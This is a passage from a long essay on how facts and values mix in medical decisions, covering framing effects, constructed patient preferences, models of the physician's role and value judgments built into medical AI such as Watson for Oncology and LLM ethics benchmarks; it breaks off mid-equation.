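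Harvard and Winsberg point out that Jeffrey left open whether science could be free of values, because his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he did not think anyone had one. Dressel concludes that an ideal scientist could set every threshold by the goals of science alone, but sometimes ought to consider the wider consequences as well. Setting thresholds by the goals of science alone is of little use to a physician, who is trying to help a patient, not to advance science. It is also no use to an obstetrician in Texas, where the law requires a verdict rather than a probability.

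Patients may also find a bare probability hard to use. Ben-Moshe, Levinstein and Livengood, in *Probability and informed consent*, imagine a man named Jack whose physician tells him that his vasectomy has a 1 percent chance of failing. She might mean that 1 percent of her own patients' vasectomies have failed, or 1 percent of those in the country over the past ten years. She might also mean that she is 1 percent confident that Jack's will fail. If the figure comes from her own patients and Jack is younger than most of them, he may reasonably wonder whether it applies to him. If it is her personal estimate, he may want to know whether other physicians agree.

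The same figure can also be based on very different amounts of evidence. Jack's wife, Jill, hears that an epidural during labor has a 0.0006 percent chance of causing permanent injury. The number comes from a British study that found one such injury in 161,550 obstetric epidurals. It would sound just as precise if it had come from a few hundred cases, but it would deserve much less trust.

The third problem is that true and well-supported figures can still point to the wrong treatment. Ben-Moshe and colleagues give the example of a dishonest kidney specialist, with success rates loosely based on a real study of kidney stone treatments.

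| Success rate | Open surgery | Less invasive surgery |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 72 percent | 83 percent |
| Small stones | 92 percent | 87 percent |
| Large stones | 71 percent | 69 percent |

Open surgery works better for both small and large stones, but it looks worse overall because surgeons used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The specialist earns more from the less invasive operation, so he tells patients only the overall figures. Everything he tells them is true, and nearly all of them choose the less invasive operation.

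Ben-Moshe and colleagues suggest that physicians ask patients whether they want to hear about the risks, and then explain what each probability means, how good the evidence for it is and whether it is a sound guide to the decision. They admit that this would require far more training in statistics than physicians now get. Brown cites studies in which 28 to 40 percent of doctors got at least one of three simple questions wrong, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000. Many physicians also misjudge how likely a patient with a positive screening test is to have the disease. These errors limit Jeffrey's proposal, which depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that physicians report.

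### How the wording changes the choice

Even a physician with excellent figures has to choose how to word them. In *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making*, Lynøe, Helgesson and Juth (2018) note that she can say that 92 percent of patients survive an operation or that 8 percent die. She can also call a bulging artery a "ticking bomb" or the surgery to repair it a "routine operation." The two percentages give the same information, so a patient who considered only the facts and her own values would respond to both in the same way.

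The way medical facts are worded can affect which treatment people choose. For *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and the psychologist Amos Tversky asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people were given the probability of living and others the probability of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive compared with radiation when the figures were about living.

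This may be because a list of deaths draws attention to the patients who die from the operation itself. Medical training did not protect the physicians from the effect. A surgeon who prefers to operate could therefore get more patients to agree by talking about survival rather than deaths, perhaps without realizing it.

Surgery was also more attractive when people knew which treatment was which, and when they read about life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive or dead at various times. The first effect may be reasonable, because people who know that a treatment is surgery can consider other things they believe or care about. It is much harder to defend choosing differently because the same odds are described as "32 percent dead" instead of "68 percent alive."

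Physicians also can't correct for framing with a single rule, because its effect differs between decisions. *Numbers do not add up*, a 2021 article on the same kind of choice, notes that talk of deaths turns people away from the riskier treatment. This is the opposite of the classic framing effect, in which talk of losses makes people more willing to take risks. The article reports that some other medical decisions, such as those about prevention, follow the classic pattern.

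A partial remedy is to give both versions: "Of 100 people who have this operation, 92 survive it and 8 die." The same approach works for the gestational diabetes figures, since "40 percent higher" sounds more alarming than "8 percentage points higher." According to Brown, medical journals and leaflets often give a treatment's benefits in relative terms and its harms in absolute terms, which makes the treatment look better than it is. A physician who gives the risk with and without treatment, for both benefits and harms, removes most of this distortion without deciding anything about the patient's values.

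### When values change what physicians believe

Lynøe and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a physician's personal values may determine what she takes the facts to be, usually without her noticing. They call the result a value-impregnated factual claim. This differs from inductive risk, where a physician sensibly demands more evidence because a mistake would be terrible. A physician who believes an operation is dangerous because she disapproves of it is making an error. Lynøe and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it varies a good deal.

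A historical example is abortion in Sweden. From 1946, a woman could have a legal abortion on social grounds if two physicians, usually a gynecologist and a psychiatrist, found her account of her circumstances trustworthy. Until 1964, physicians rejected a large majority of these requests. The number of abortions rose considerably over the next ten years, before a more liberal law took effect in 1975. The hypothesis is that physicians' values had become more liberal, which made the women seem more believable to them.

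The paper concedes that women may have begun to describe their circumstances more coherently. More women may also have applied once they expected to succeed, which would have raised the number of abortions even if physicians had not changed. Or physicians may have stopped caring whether a woman's story was true before they signed the certificate. Similarly, when Swedish law did not allow sterilization for family planning, some physicians recorded a medical or eugenic reason instead. Those physicians' values affected what they wrote on the form but not what they believed.

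A study of Swedish gynecologists and general practitioners gives the hypothesis better support. It asked about hymen restoration, a minor operation that some young women request because they fear violence if they don't bleed on their wedding night. Physicians who would never perform it said it was risky and didn't work, and doubted that the woman's life was in danger. Those willing to perform it said it was simple, safe and effective. Their beliefs may have led to their willingness, rather than the reverse. But the risk of the surgery has nothing to do with whether the woman is telling the truth about the threat, so it is suspicious that the physicians who called the surgery risky also doubted the threat.

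The evidence on palliative sedation consists of two cases that one palliative care physician told the authors about. Both patients were women of about the same age dying of lung cancer, and both asked to be kept deeply sedated until death. Physicians generally allow this only if a symptom is refractory, meaning treatment can't control it.

High doses of cortisone made the first woman's nausea tolerable, but the drug had changed her face and body, and she did not want her family to remember her "as a monster." Her physician refused to sedate her, reasoning that vanity did not justify sedation and that her nausea was treatable. Morphine could treat the second woman's pain, but it left her unable to concentrate on reading, so she went without it during the day. Her physician agreed to sedate her.

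Lynøe and colleagues conclude that the physician respected a love of books more than a concern for appearance, and that this affected the judgment of whether the symptoms were refractory. They may be right, but the second woman was in increasingly intolerable pain when she asked, while the first woman's nausea was under control. The physician could have been responding to that difference alone. The cases illustrate the hypothesis, but two secondhand accounts are weak evidence for it.

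Judgments of competence matter most to the division of labor, because a patient physicians find incompetent loses the right to decide. Lynøe and colleagues cite a survey by Hermann and colleagues about patients who refuse life-saving chemotherapy and ask for assisted suicide instead. Of the 637 physicians who answered the relevant question, 26.1 percent said that their own values influenced their judgment of a patient's competence "rather much" or "very much." Another 51.5 percent said "rather little," and 22.4 percent said not at all. In separate interviews, Swedish psychiatrists tended to judge patients competent if they accepted the recommended treatment and incompetent if they didn't.

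The survey relied on physicians' self-reports, so it can't show how often their values changed the outcome. Physicians may also fail to notice such an influence or be reluctant to admit it. Still, it is worrying that a quarter of them reported a substantial influence. If a physician finds patients incompetent because she disagrees with them, patients who refuse the treatment she favors lose the right to refuse it.

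### How much of the division survives

Veatch held that the ideal physician must keep her values to herself, but he also doubted that medical facts are free of values. Lantos objected that if every so-called fact incorporates values, this physician must give up facts as well, which leaves her with nothing to say.

The objection fails because value judgments can influence a claim without making it useless. In the NSABP B-06 breast cancer trial, the researchers' values influenced their decision to count how many women were alive after 20 years, but those values don't explain why survival was almost the same with either operation. A woman with quite different priorities can rely on that result, though she may also want to know about things the researchers didn't count. Veatch could accept all this, because his main argument requires only that medical training doesn't make physicians experts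 on what patients should want.

Veatch's remedy was to pair patients with physicians who share their deepest values. A like-minded physician would probably mention the outcomes her patient cares about and set thresholds he would accept. But sharing values does not protect them from mistaken beliefs. If both disapprove of an operation, for example, both may overestimate its dangers.

Rudner proposed that scientists become precise about the value judgments they make, and physicians could do the same. The physician who wants to treat the possible clot could say, "I would treat you at anything above 10 percent, because I think missing a clot is much worse than giving you a drug you don't need. You may see it differently." This works well for thresholds, but less well for choices researchers made years earlier, which the physician may know nothing about, and it can't work for values she doesn't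 realize are affecting her. A second opinion, which Brown recommends, is more useful in those cases, particularly from someone who doesn't share the first physician's views. That seems especially important before anyone declares a patient incompetent for refusing treatment.

Brown thinks that even a patient who understands these problems will usually do best to defer to medical opinion, because a physician's flawed knowledge is still likely to be better than the patient's own. This is good advice about the probability of a clot, but poor advice about how much worse it would be to miss one than to raise a false alarm. If the physician announces only a conclusion, the patient can't accept the probability estimate while questioning how the two errors were weighed.

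The division of labor therefore still describes who has authority over what, but it gets the order of the steps wrong. In Eddy's account, the physician estimates the outcomes and then leaves the patient to compare them. But a physician needs to know some of the patient's values at the first step, to decide which outcomes to mention and which probabilities are high enough to matter. If a man thinks a missed clot would be a hundred times as bad as needless treatment, he should hear about a 2 percent chance of one, but his physician may not think to mention it unless she has asked how he weighs the two.

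## Whether patients arrive with settled values

Asking a patient how he weighs a missed clot against needless treatment presupposes that he has an answer. According to the informative model, he does, because patients know their own values and lack only facts. Emanuel and Emanuel considered this the model's most important mistake. They argued that people are often unsure what they want and can change what they want by thinking about it.

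Their argument relies on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. The Emanuels used the term for the general capacity to reflect on our wishes and revise them, and they thought autonomy depends on it. A patient who acts on whatever she wants at the time of her appointment controls the decision, but she may not be autonomous in this sense. The Emanuels added that people reflect this way with others who know them well, and the informative physician takes no part in it.

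The informative physician doesn't prevent it either, since a woman can take the figures home and talk them over with her sister. The objection therefore works only if the physician can add something to that conversation. A specialist who has met her twice hardly knows her well, but he may know much better than her sister how an illness and its treatment affect people's lives.

The Emanuels describe a 65-year-old woman who has been treated for acute leukemia and has clearly decided against another round of intensive chemotherapy if the cancer returns. It returns a few months before her first grandchild is due, and she is torn between refusing the chemotherapy and risking it in the hope of seeing the child.

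Her values may have stayed the same. She may always have loved her family and dreaded the hospital, and her earlier decision combined those values with a belief about what more chemotherapy could give her. The pregnancy changed what it could give her. But she may never have had to weigh that love against that dread before. If so, she had not yet decided how much each mattered to her in a choice like this, and no fact about leukemia could decide it for her.

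### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it when asked about it rather than recalling it. If patients often construct their treatment preferences, small changes in how they are asked should change their answers. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested this with real legal documents.

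Researchers recruited 132 outpatients in Philadelphia who were at least 50 and had incurable diseases of the chest, such as lung cancer. They randomly gave each patient one of three versions of an advance directive, a form for recording what care a patient wants if they can no longer decide. One version came with X's already marked beside the goal of relieving pain and suffering and beside the choice to refuse treatments such as feeding tubes. Another had X's beside extending life and accepting those treatments. The third had no marks. All three offered the same options, and patients could cross out any mark and choose something else.

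| Percentage of patients | Comfort already marked | Nothing marked | Longer life already marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort as their overall goal | 77 | 61 | 43 |
| Refused a feeding tube | 54 | 45 | 26 |
| Refused CPR | 42 | 32 | 20 |
| Chose comfort, counting patients who never returned the form | 50 | 47 | 31 |

The first three rows cover the 94 patients whose completed forms the researchers analyzed. Of those who had to cross out a mark to choose comfort, 43 percent chose it. Of those who found comfort already marked, 77 percent chose it. If no one rejected an option because it was already marked, about a third of the patients had end-of-life goals that depended on which form they happened to get.

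The researchers later phoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form.

Halpern and colleagues concluded that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about such care. This seems true of the third of patients who followed the form, but less so of the others. The study was also small, and it excluded everyone who already had an advance directive. They made up more than half of the patients the research nurse questioned, and they probably had the most settled views. But the effect has also appeared outside Philadelphia. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports that 66 percent of Chinese cancer patients near the end of life chose life-extending care when that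 option was already marked on the form, compared with about 33 percent when comfort was marked.

### Imagining an illness

Other patients have a firm preference based on a false belief about what an illness is like. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) compared 49 people whose kidneys had failed with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. The patients had dialysis three times a week, for about three hours each time. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments during the day, and each time they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

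The dialysis patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38, so they expected to feel bad more than good. The patients made a similar mistake about health. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the healthy people's actual average.

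Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and they might have been the cheerful ones. However, many of those who declined rated their mood in a typical week, and their average was 0.74. Patients may also have lowered their standards, calling a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant." Riis and colleagues doubted this but could not rule it out. They also pointed out that people value things besides mood, such as achievement. Someone on dialysis may feel cheerful most of the day and still have lost a career that mattered to her.

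The gap between how patients and healthy people rate health is sometimes smaller. In *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, 5,037 people with chronic back pain rated their own health only 0.069 higher than the public's ratings implied, on a scale where 1 is the best health. A review described in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical illnesses, but that patients gave higher values when they rated their own illnesses. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the gap comes from how researchers measure it.

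People also don't adapt to everything. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients after a colostomy, an operation that makes the bowel empty through an opening in the abdomen. Patients with a permanent colostomy adapted to it, while those who might have it reversed did not. A physician therefore can't promise every patient that they will adapt to their condition.

### How value weights depend on facts

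In the earlier example of a cancer treatment that saved 3 men in 100 and left 15 incontinent, the treatment was worth having if *w* was below 0.2, where *w* was how bad a man thought lasting incontinence would be compared with death. That number seemed to be purely a matter of values. But part of it is a forecast of how he would feel, which we can separate out by writing

*w* = *a* × *m* + *d*

Here *m* is how much incontinence would actually lower his mood, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and *a* is how much his mood matters to him. The last term, *d*, is how bad incontinence would be for him even if it didn't lower his mood, perhaps because he would have to give up work he thinks important.

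Suppose a man's *a* is 0.5 and his *d* is 0.05 (these numbers are invented too). If he expects incontinence to make him miserable and sets *m* at 0.5, his *w* is 0.30 and he should refuse the treatment. If he then learns that men like him usually adapt and that 0.1 is a better estimate, his *w* falls to 0.10 and he should accept it, although he cares about the same things as before. If his *d* were 0.25 instead, the same news would lower his *w* only from 0.50 to 0.30, and he should still refuse.

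Eddy's second step, comparing how desirable the outcomes are, therefore depends partly on facts. Researchers can study *m*, and a physician who has treated hundreds of incontinent men may estimate it better than a man who has never been incontinent. The physician cannot learn what *a* and *d* should be from either the research or his experience. If he tells a frightened patient that people on dialysis seem to feel about as good as other people, he is correcting the patient's forecast, just as he would if the patient overestimated the risk of surgery.

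Facts and values are harder to separate when an illness changes what people care about. A runner who loses the use of her legs may come to care less about running and more about music, and may rate her life higher than she would have expected. A physician can tell her that this often happens. But no study can show whether she should base her decision on what she cares about now or what she would care about later.

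Governments face a similar choice when they decide which treatments to pay for. According to *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes*, most national guidelines use the general public's valuations of illnesses for reasons of democratic legitimacy, though these valuations are usually lower than patients' own. Democratic legitimacy is a reason to give the public a say, but it doesn't show that healthy people understand the illnesses better than patients do.

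### Helping, persuading and arguing

If patients' values can be unclear, conflicting or based on bad forecasts, physicians might do more than supply facts. In the interpretive model, the physician acts as a counselor who helps the patient work out what she cares about and which treatment fits it. Emanuel and Emanuel imagined such a physician talking to the divorced woman of 43 with breast cancer. He suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also to keep a healthy self-image and have time outside the hospital, and that radiation fits these goals better than months of chemotherapy with a doubtful benefit. Then he asks, "Do I understand you?" and offers to talk again in a few days.

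This model is attractive because it helps people who are confused or torn without telling them what to value. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* likewise argues that clinicians should help patients construct preferences that fit their other commitments, rather than only elicit the preferences they already have.

The deliberative physician also argues that some health-related values are worthier than others. He advises the same woman to join a trial of chemotherapy, partly because she would get excellent care and partly to help future patients, as women in earlier trials helped her. The Emanuels preferred this model. They pointed out that we already expect physicians to urge smokers to quit and to urge patients with HIV to practice safer sex, which benefits other people. A purely interpretive physician would have little to say to a smoker who knows exactly what he wants. But in the breast cancer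 example, the physician brings up altruism, and nothing in the case suggests that the woman had been thinking about it.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further and wants physicians to discuss what would be best for the patient all things considered, not only for her health. He thinks a physician should be "not merely a fact-provider but also an argument-provider," as quoted in *Paternalistic persuasion*. He defended this view, which he called liberal rationalism, in *Liberal rationalism and medical decision-making* (1997), a reply to Veatch's proposal that patients find physicians who share their deepest values. Savulescu granted that the proposal is plausible if whatever a person values is good for her. But if some things are good for people whether or not they want them, he argued, a patient needs a reasonable and empathic physician to argue with more than she needs one who agrees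 with her.

Savulescu and others applied this view to an experimental brain implant for severe chronic pain. Maslen, Cheeran and colleagues (2017), in *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments*, report that the implant relieved many patients' distress but gave some of them seizures. They imagine a writer who can't concentrate because of her pain and reasonably accepts the risk. They also imagine a woman who loves to drive and reasonably declines the implant, because she could lose the right to drive if she had seizures.

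Each woman knows her own pain better than any physician does, but neither woman has had a seizure. Constant pain might also lead a patient to focus on relief and hardly consider what seizures would be like. Maslen and colleagues therefore recommend that physicians prompt patients to imagine the seizures vividly and, if possible, let them talk to someone who has had them. This advice doesn't depend on Savulescu's premise that some things are good for people regardless of what they want, because anyone who wants to live by her own values has reason to want a more accurate idea of what her options would be like.

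In all three approaches, the physician's own values may influence the decision unnoticed. The Emanuels admitted that an interpretive physician with little time or skill may impose his values "under the guise of articulating the patient's values," and that an overwhelmed patient may accept them. The experiment with advance directives makes this more plausible. If an X on a form can change what a third of patients choose, a physician's tone of voice probably can too, and the patient may afterwards be sure the choice was her own.

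The influence of the interpretive physician, who may look the most modest of the three, is the hardest to detect because he presents his conclusion as the patient's. A physician who says "I think you should value this" at least gives her something to disagree with, though he may also press harder. In *Existential autonomy*, Madder replied to Savulescu from an anesthetist's point of view that doctors should say which course is medically best but otherwise help patients make their own choices. Savulescu also leaves the final choice to the patient, but the two differ over how strongly a physician can argue before a sick person stops feeling free to say no.

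### Choosing goals, or choosing someone to decide

Muriel Gillick, a physician, spent decades trying to share decisions with her patients and found that more and more of them wanted her to recommend something. In *Re-Engineering Shared Decision-Making*, Gillick (2015) proposes that patients choose goals instead of treatments. The patient decides whether they most want to live longer whatever the consequences, stay independent, or be comfortable, and the physician works out which treatment serves that goal best. Gillick notes that hardly anyone expects patients to pick the antibiotic for their own pneumonia. She also thinks patients are often unclear about their goals, which change with age and health, so the physician has to help them choose goals too.

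*Shared decision-making for older adults with cardiovascular disease* (Backman, Levine and colleagues, 2019) describes two patients for whom this worked well. Both had a severely narrowed heart valve that physicians could replace. A 92-year-old musician wanted to go on working and had the procedure. His kidneys failed and he became dependent on dialysis, but he reported a good quality of life and kept writing music until he died at 94. A 95-year-old woman's family was eager for the procedure to "save her life," but she wanted to go back to her home, her plants and her sun room, and she left the hospital with hospice care at home.

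Knowing the goals settled both cases because each patient had one goal that mattered far more than the rest. Most people want to live long, stay independent and be comfortable, and ranking these goals doesn't show how much of one they would give up for another. If a man ranks a longer life above comfort, that doesn't settle whether he should have a treatment that adds a week of life and causes a month of nausea. His physician needs a value weight to decide, and a physician who doesn't ask the patient for one will have to use his own. Gillick asks why we are so intent on having patients choose between chemotherapy and radiation. One good reason is that patients care about the differences in side effects.

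Davies and Parker (2022), in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, are sympathetic to the idea of physicians advising patients on values. Unlike relatives, physicians can combine such advice with medical knowledge, and they have seen how people cope with illness. But Davies and Parker warn that discussion can add to a patient's burden as well as relieve it. A woman who arrives with a clear idea of what she wants may leave in distress because her doctor has challenged it.

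Davies and Parker propose letting patients who find a decision overwhelming appoint their doctor as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to decide in their interests. The patient would formally hand over a particular decision and could take it back at any time. Many patients might want this arrangement. Davies and Parker cite a survey of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, in which 69 percent preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. In a much larger analysis of several studies, the figure was 32 percent.

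Patients already hand over decisions informally, but a patient who says "You choose" may mean that she agrees with the doctor's suggestion or that she wants him to decide for her. A formal step for handing over the decision would remove the doubt. It would also give a domineering doctor a new way to take control, so Davies and Parker suggest that a senior colleague or a relative could review the arrangement. Doctors often misjudge what patients care about most, so a doctor who agrees to decide still has to ask the patient what matters to her.

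### "What would you do?"

Suppose the woman with leukemia asks her oncologist this question. Suppose also that chemotherapy would raise her chance of living to see her grandchild from 20 to 50 percent (the figures are invented), but would probably keep her in the hospital for most of the time until the birth.

If the oncologist simply says "I'd have it," the woman learns about his preferences, which may reflect his own circumstances, such as being forty with small children. Another oncologist who accepts the same figures might refuse, just as Pamela Hartzband and her husband would have made opposite choices about thyroid surgery. The informative physician would avoid this problem by declining to answer, but the woman already has the figures and is asking because she can't decide from them alone.

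An interpretive oncologist would ask the patient what she most wanted to avoid when she decided against more chemotherapy. If she says she didn't want to suffer for nothing, her reason for refusing may no longer apply because of the grandchild. If she says she could never be that sick again, her reason still applies.

A deliberative oncologist, or one who followed Savulescu, might tell the patient that meeting a grandchild is worth some hard months and explain why he thinks so. She might answer that her daughter needs her to be calm and at home more than to be at the birth. She would have rejected his advice but would understand her own reasons better than when she came in.

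Gillick's approach would bring out two goals, seeing the child and staying out of the hospital, but these goals conflict. The oncologist would still have to ask the patient how much time in the hospital she would accept for the extra 30 percentage points. Davies and Parker would want him to find out first whether she is asking for his opinion or asking him to decide.

A good answer could borrow from several of these. "I can tell you what I think, or I can decide for you if you'd really prefer that. People usually find the second round about as hard as the first. You've talked more about the baby than about anything else, so I lean toward trying it and stopping if it gets too bad. But I'm a grandfather, and that may be coloring my view." She can check each part separately. She can ask how he knows what the second round is like, tell him he has misunderstood her, or discount his feelings about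 grandchildren.

### Who has authority over an unsettled preference

These objections refute the informative model's assumption that patients arrive with a complete set of value weights, but not the claim that medical training fails to teach physicians what patients ought to care about. An oncologist who helps a woman discover that she would endure a great deal to see her grandchild has learned this from her, not from oncology. The alternatives to the informative model don't give him the final decision either, unless she hands it to him.

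These results do weaken one of the President's Commission's two reasons for leaving the decision to the patient, that patients tend to be the best judges of their own well-being. Many of the patients who followed whichever form they received probably had no settled preference for a physician, or a computer program, to discover beforehand, so they could hardly have been experts on it. The Commission's other reason, respect for the person, still applies to them, because a patient who forms a preference during a conversation has still made up her own mind, and she will live with the result.

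The division of labor applies less well if someone else has largely made up a patient's mind for her. Physicians can't find this out just by asking whether she is happy with her choice. All but two of the patients in the Philadelphia study stood by their choices, even though the form had apparently swayed some of them. Raising the question again a few days later, with the opposite emphasis, would reveal more. An oncologist who first asked what she would go through to see her grandchild could begin the next conversation by asking what she would want from those months if she spent them at home.

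## Accurate medical AI and the values in its recommendations

Patients increasingly take their medical questions to AI systems as well as to doctors. Such a system can serve as an AI adviser, which predicts the consequences of the options or recommends one of them but has no power to decide. A diagnostic question has a right answer, even if nobody has found it yet, but when care is preference-sensitive, there may be no right answer about treatment until someone has said what the patient cares about. A system could therefore be excellent at diagnosis and still have no good basis for recommending a treatment.

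### Finding the diagnosis

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. The system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it got 83 percent right on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

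Most medical AI diagnoses from all of a patient's symptoms, scans and lab results at once, but MAI-DxO works step by step, as Reuters explained in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A program called an orchestrator has an AI model simulate a panel of clinical experts. The panel chooses what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, 2025), reported that this method improved models from several companies, so the gain doesn't depend on one unusually good model.

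The comparison with physicians has a weakness. Park (2026), in iNews24's *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners. A hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team. But the system's lead over generalists is large, and generalists are the doctors most people see first. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should show how well the system does outside simulations.

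Diagnosis still involves some value judgments. MAI-DxO weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its cost, and Park reports that this cut the estimated cost of testing to between a third and a half of what existing systems would spend. But a cheap test can be painful or frightening, and how long to keep testing depends on how bad it would be to miss a disease. These judgments affect how the system looks for a diagnosis, but once doctors have agreed on what counts as a disease, the judgments don't affect whether the patient has it.

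Suppose an AI system correctly finds a man's early prostate cancer. It may also estimate his personal risks so well that the right choice no longer depends on his preferences. If it doesn't, he still has to weigh a higher risk of metastases against a higher risk of needing pads for incontinence, even if the system's diagnoses are always right.

### Ranking treatments by survival

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined a system that did recommend treatments, IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson took a cancer patient's details from the medical record, and the doctor checked them and added anything missing. The system then drew on more than 300 journals, more than 200 textbooks and its training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It produced a list of treatments ranked by disease-free survival and colored green for recommended,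 amber for worth considering, or red for not recommended.

McDougall objected that this ranking gave every patient the same goal, a longer life, although some people with terminal cancer want more chemotherapy and others want comfort. In the earlier invented example of a cancer treatment that left some men incontinent, ranking by survival alone would amount to setting *w*, how bad a man thinks incontinence is compared with death, to zero for everyone. A treatment that saved one man in a thousand and left 150 incontinent would then rank first, even though going without it was better at every weight the example assumed to be reasonable.

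Disease-free survival measures how long patients live without their cancer coming back, and a treatment can delay a recurrence without extending anyone's life. So Watson's ranking also involved a choice between two medical goods, delayed recurrence and longer life, and Veatch thought medicine had no method for making that kind of choice.

McDougall also worried that doctors and patients would not notice that Watson's ranking was a value judgment. The color-coded list did not encourage them to think of it that way, and they might suppose that the computer had worked out the right answer. This would be Veatch's generalization of expertise again, with software in the physician's place.

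A defender of Watson could reply that the patient's values come in afterwards, when the doctor has seen the list and each treatment's side effects and discusses them with the patient. McDougall answered that the ranking should be based on the patient's values, and that considering them only in response to a finished list diminishes the patient's role. The Philadelphia experiment with advance directives gives her some support, since a green label may well sway patients as the marks on those forms did.

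She wanted to keep such systems but make them value-flexible, so that they rank treatments by the values of the particular patient. She modeled this on a computer simulation for urban planning, a field full of disputes. The simulation's designers decided not to favor any group's values in advance, so each group could say what mattered most to it and judge the alternatives accordingly. A cancer system built this way would collect something like each man's *w* before ranking any treatments. This might improve on ordinary practice, because many doctors never ask what their patients value.

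### Advice and decisions

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argued that the alarm was misplaced. He objected that Watson is machine learning and not AI, but this doesn't affect McDougall's argument, since any system that ranks treatments needs something to rank them by. He also argued that such software is better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of each patient's wishes. McDougall could agree, because she was asking for software that does this.

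His strongest point was that Watson gives advice and leaves the decision to the doctor and patient. He added that doctors could always put undue pressure on patients through the way they gave advice, so the problem is not new. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will take over the decision, but a weaker one to McDougall, because a ranking includes a value judgment as well as evidence. Whoever ranks a drug that prolongs life against one with milder side effects has already judged how much each benefit matters.

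Di Nucci ended by worrying that if Watson included the patient's values in its calculations, its advice might become opaque and no longer "purely medical." When medical goods conflict, no ranking is purely medical, but the worry about opacity is sound. A woman who saw only a final score couldn't tell whether a drug ranked low because it rarely works or because the software predicted that she would hate the side effects. A better system would show her the estimated outcomes separately and let her see how the ranking changes when she adjusts the weight given to each.

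McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, denying that she had predicted a technological apocalypse and repeating that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggested a way to measure the effect. Researchers who study decision aids already check whether patients' choices match their values, and they could do the same for patients whose doctors use an AI system. A system that made patients better informed but less likely to choose what fits their values would fail this test, however accurate it was.

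### What models recommend when physicians disagree

Anyone could look up what Watson ranked by in its documentation. The large language models behind today's chatbots have no such formula to look up, so researchers have to infer their priorities from what they recommend. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for doing this, called VALUEPRISM.

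The test has 50 dilemmas, each with a patient's story and two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to involuntarily hold a patient in a psychiatric emergency. The researchers labeled each option by whether it promotes, violates or doesn't affect four standard values in medical ethics: autonomy (following the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone involved). Neither option could be better on every value. A language model drafted the cases from published ones, and physicians then screened 110 of them, threw out 60 and edited about half of the rest.

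Twelve models answered each of the 50 cases ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once. The physicians often disagreed, with no more than 70 percent choosing the same option in 24 of the cases. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases. The models were also no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians than on the others.

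Chandak and colleagues checked whether the models were just reacting to the wording. When the researchers reworded the stories without changing their meaning, three leading models changed their answers less than 9 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the researchers repeated the same question. When they reversed the ethically important details, the models changed their answers 23 percent of the time. So the models do respond to values, although most of their answers stayed the same. When the researchers asked only for medical advice, without requiring a choice, about 99 percent of the answers still recommended one of the two options.

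In these results, each model behaves like one physician with firm opinions. The results don't show that a model is more rigid than a physician, because the study compared ten answers from one model with single answers from 25 different people. A physician who faced the same case ten times would probably repeat herself too.

The same caution applies to part of Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues' *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), which used older models. People and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the models' answers. However, the models rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers allowed it, while people were much more willing to express indecision. That does suggest a difference between a model and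 an individual person.

To estimate priorities, Chandak and colleagues fitted this equation to each model's answers:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*_A Δ_A + *w*_B Δ_B + *w*_N Δ_N + *w*_J Δ_J

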